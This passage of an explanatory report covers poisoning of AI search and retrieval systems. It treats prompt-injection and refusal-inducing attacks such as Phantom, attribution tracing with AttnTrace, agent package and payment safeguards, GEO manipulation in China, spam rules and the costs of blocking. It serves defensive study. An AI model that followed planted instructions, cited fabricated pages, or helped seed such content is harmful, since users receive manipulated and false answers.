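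The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much these defences reduce correct answers. Phantom, an attack meant to make the system refuse to answer, failed completely on this data. During that attack, the undefended system answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. RobustRAG refused 14% of the questions, which is the failure Phantom was meant to cause. This might be more acceptable in a system that answers questions from a company's manual than in a general search engine, where users would notice many more missing answers.

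The choice of model mattered less than the choice of defence. In the prompt-injection test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer 65% of the time, while most of the other nine did so more than 90% of the time. All these models have since been replaced, so the ranking of the methods is now more useful than the percentages.

### Finding the page responsible

When someone reports a false answer, an investigator needs to know which text caused it. Asking the model is unreliable, because planted text can also contain instructions to cite something else. An older approach removes passages in different combinations and measures how the answer changes, which requires running the model many times.

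*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each input token influences the output. Most tokens in a planted passage contribute little, so AttnTrace averages only the highest weights in each passage. Several planted passages making the same claim can split the model's attention, which makes each look less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages and averages the results.

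On HotpotQA, 95% of the passages AttnTrace flagged were malicious (precision), and it found 95% of the malicious passages (recall). TracLLM, an earlier method, scored 80% on both measures and took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. AttnTrace is fast enough for investigating complaints, but checking 10,000 answers one after another would take about 28 hours.

Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace also resisted an attack they designed to evade it. The method needs a record of the retrieved text and access to the model's internal numbers. Without that access, an outsider investigating ChatGPT would have to run an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B on the same text, and that model may rely on different passages than ChatGPT did. Someone also has to notice that the answer is wrong before tracing can begin.

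### Warning the reader

A warning keeps the information available and lets the user judge it. India TV, summarising a BBC investigation, reports that chatbots sometimes flag uncertain answers or tell users to check elsewhere, and that some now skip questionable sites. OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their defences to the BBC.

In its answer about Volnoye, Claude gave readers a useful warning by naming its source and noting the lack of independent confirmation. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help readers tell a good answer from a bad one. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that search specialist Lily Ray advises users to assume they are "being manipulated" until better systems exist. Users who followed that advice would have to check every answer, which would remove much of the reason for using an assistant.

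### Before an agent acts

Defences at the last step can work even when no one recognises a false claim. An agent that can't access a company's passwords can't leak them, whatever it reads. A developer can run new code in an isolated environment, give the agent temporary access to one project, and let it connect only to the addresses it needs. These limits take time to set up and prevent some useful work. For example, an agent without permission to pay invoices can't pay genuine ones.

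An approved package list blocks invented names even after an attacker has registered them. The agent can install only packages that someone has reviewed, ideally in fixed versions so that an update can't add malicious code unnoticed. Developers have to wait for a review when they need a new package, and a small company may have nobody to do it. An attacker can still try to take over a package already on the list, but that is harder than registering an unused name.

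When an agent asks people to confirm every action, they stop reading the requests because they are almost always harmless. If one installation in 10,000 is malicious and an agent asks for approval of 50 installations a day, the reviewer will see a malicious request about once every 200 days. Each request would be easier to take seriously if the agent asked only about unfamiliar packages, new payment details or access to secrets.

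The confirmation must also include information that the attacker didn't write. A request to install "postmark-mcp" looks reasonable to someone who uses Postmark, and the package's age and its owner's other packages would help them more than its description. For a payment, the person can phone a number already in the company's records rather than the one on the invoice.

### Google's spam rules

Google's spam policy now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Pages that break the policy can lose their place in the results. PPC Land (2026) reports that the change, made on 15 May 2026, only confirmed that existing rules apply to AI answers.

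Google released four spam updates in the first nine months of 2026, up from one in 2025 (Ray, *Prediction*, Search Engine Journal). Google explained the increase by saying that there is much more new content and that it is using AI to catch more spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). But *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google's research suggests judging pages by the quality of their text may no longer be enough.

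*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the gap between Google's spam updates had shrunk to 37 days by the autumn. If Google caught planted pages only during these updates, a page published at a random time would survive for about 18 days on average. In the earlier $500 example, that would produce about 1,480 false answers at $0.34 each. Google can also remove spam between updates, so the page could produce fewer false answers, but frequent updates alone don't make the attack expensive.

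Ray measured the effect on "best of" lists in which companies rank their own products first. Google's AI Overviews cited these lists 38% less often than before. She also examined 100 searches for business software and found that when an AI answer cited such a list, it left the list's publisher out of its recommendations 83% of the time.

These are the best figures available on the crackdown's effect, but they don't show that the policy change caused the shift in citations. Chen and Koudas found that citations shift over a few weeks anyway, and the figures cover only business software. Rijo also notes that Ray's consultancy works with companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. The lists she studied were open self-promotion, which is easier to recognise than a comment from a supposed customer. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement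 Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the WARP study as evidence that enforcement at the source is difficult.

Planting still works on some subjects. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, October 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools for the English-language web cited it within a week, while the team's attempts on other topics mostly failed. As in the hot-dog trick, the subject was invented and had no competing pages. The experiment doesn't directly test Google's policy, which doesn't bind other companies' search tools.

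### China's response to GEO

Chinese authorities already had laws they could apply when CCTV exposed the Apollo-9 trick. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) lists laws against false advertising and unfair competition, along with 2023 rules that require public AI services to produce lawful and truthful output. The market regulator made AI-generated advertising an enforcement priority later that month. All social media accounts linked to the Liqing software disappeared after the broadcast, according to Thanh Niên's *Vụ 'đầu độc AI' gây phẫn nộ ở Trung Quốc* (2026).

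Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes a voluntary five-part GEO standard that China's advertising industry published in September 2026. The standard defines GEO, sets out how to measure results and what a contract may promise, and separates optimisation from manipulation. The article suggests that the industry wanted to get ahead of stricter regulation and protect the reputation of legitimate agencies, so the standard may favour those agencies' methods.

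It is difficult to prove in court that a particular article changed a chatbot's answer. 陈 and 朱, two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that prosecutors often don't have to. A fabricated ranking can be false advertising even if no AI system cites it and nobody buys the product. Proof of an effect on the chatbot matters when someone is accused of disrupting the AI service, and one bad answer isn't enough to support that accusation. Investigators would need repeated tests over time and records of what the seller published.

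陈 and 朱 would assign responsibility according to what each party knew and could control. A company that orders fake reviews would usually bear the main responsibility, and the GEO firm couldn't excuse itself by claiming that it only provided a technical service. The AI company would not be automatically exempt, or liable for everything it cites. They also warn that deleting the original article is not enough, because reposts and stored copies can keep supplying the false claim.

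The GEO trade continued after the scandal. Beijing Youth Daily (2026) found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade, and that sellers now described their service as "source management" and more accurate "brand cognition" rather than influence over AI answers. Market figures can't show whether the crackdown reduced fabrication, partly because estimates of the industry's size differ widely. iiMedia valued it at $5.1 billion in 2025, while the research firm Analysys put it at about $36 million.

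AI companies have also begun to advertise filters. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek opened its own search service to outside developers and said it would screen out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can recognise every manipulation.

### Sanctions and account bans

Sanctions make it harder for an operator to get paid, rent servers or do business abroad, but they don't remove pages hosted in Russia. After the EU sanctioned Yevgeny Shevchenko, the Pravda network's German site kept publishing, though by June 2026 its output had fallen far below its average. The sanctions may have contributed to that drop, but a loss of interest or money could also explain it. Reporters Without Borders found that material from sanctioned outlets still reaches chatbot users.

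AI companies publish threat reports that describe the campaigns that used their models and list the accounts they banned. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI banned accounts promoting a fake Israeli think tank. The reports can help other platforms find the rest of a network. But a ban removes a writing tool that the operator can replace with another model, or with an open one that no company can turn off. Counts of banned accounts don't show whether fewer planted pages reached readers.

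### Cheap domains and cheap blocks

Blocklists can still help defenders, although people often call the contest hopeless because a new domain costs a few dollars. Blocking a domain costs almost nothing once someone has identified it, and the attacker then usually has to get a new one into the search results.

In the earlier example, an attacker paid $50 for a replacement page, which stayed up for three days and affected 240 answers, at $0.21 each. Suppose the replacement is on a new domain, so a search returns it for only 5% of questions instead of 60%. It then affects 20 answers, at $2.50 each. If the developer also blocks the domain after two and a half hours, the expected number of affected answers falls below one, and the cost per affected answer rises to about $72. A fraudster who earns $60 from each affected answer would then lose money.

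A defence built once can also protect every user. In the 2000s, pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography until Google returned it for that search. Google changed its ranking system in 2007 to prevent this, and users didn't have to install anything. But Fortune (2024) compares Google's later trouble with false AI answers to those pranks, so the fix didn't solve the problem permanently.

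Google's rankings may also protect people who use other companies' products. Search Engine Land reports that in early 2026, several business software companies that published many self-promotional lists lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in Google within weeks. Google had not confirmed an update. Ray presumes that the companies also lost visibility in chatbots that draw on Google's results, including ChatGPT, but she doesn't demonstrate it.

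The main cost for a defender is finding the planted pages. Much of the work on state networks has come from a French government agency, non-profit groups and journalists, so taxpayers and donors have paid for information that AI companies can use for free. Blocking is also less useful on shared sites such as Reddit, because a developer who blocks the site loses the honest comments too.

### Power over publishers

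Every filter makes mistakes, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will make many. Suppose a search tool checks a million pages, of which 1% are planted. If the filter catches 90% of the planted pages and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will block 9,000 planted pages and 19,800 legitimate ones. More than two thirds of the blocked pages would be legitimate, even though the filter classified almost 98% of all pages correctly.

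The mistakes probably won't affect everyone equally. Links from other websites are easier to get in English than in Basque. A newspaper in exile may share signs of a seeded domain, such as a new domain, anonymous writers and a hidden address, because its government is hunting its staff. Search Engine Journal reports that, in Ray's experience, sites that only tried questionable tactics can suffer almost as much as pure spam. In China, smaller brands are among the keenest buyers of GEO because AI systems seldom mention them otherwise, according to Beijing Youth Daily.

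Listing unreliable sources also involves political judgement. FDD counted Al Jazeera as state-aligned and the BBC as independent, and reasonable people would classify some outlets differently. Governments can exploit that uncertainty. China's campaign against "AI poisoning" targets real fraud, but a state that already controls the press could use the same rules to remove accurate reporting it dislikes.

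These are strong reasons to limit the power to rank sources, but an assistant that searches has to rank them somehow. If it doesn't judge reliability, whoever publishes the most matching text has the advantage, and a state can afford to do that more easily than a minority-language newspaper. Speakers of less protected languages are also harmed more. In the NATO centre's study of Latvia's election, people who asked in Russian were the most exposed to hostile-state sources, so exempting Russian-language sources from checks would leave those readers with the least protection.

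Developers can reduce the danger by judging how a site behaves instead of which side it supports. Mass copying, invented authors and hidden common ownership are better grounds for a penalty than disagreement with a government. 陈 and 朱 similarly argue that publishing true information repeatedly is not illegal in itself. Developers can also label doubtful sources instead of removing them, and block outright only pages for fake banks and malicious software, which have no legitimate use.

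Publishers also need to know when a company has penalised them and how to appeal. Outside researchers could then compare how often the filter wrongly blocks sites in different languages, which an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show. A software company that loses its traffic can hire a consultant like Ray to find out why, but a small newspaper in exile usually can't afford one.
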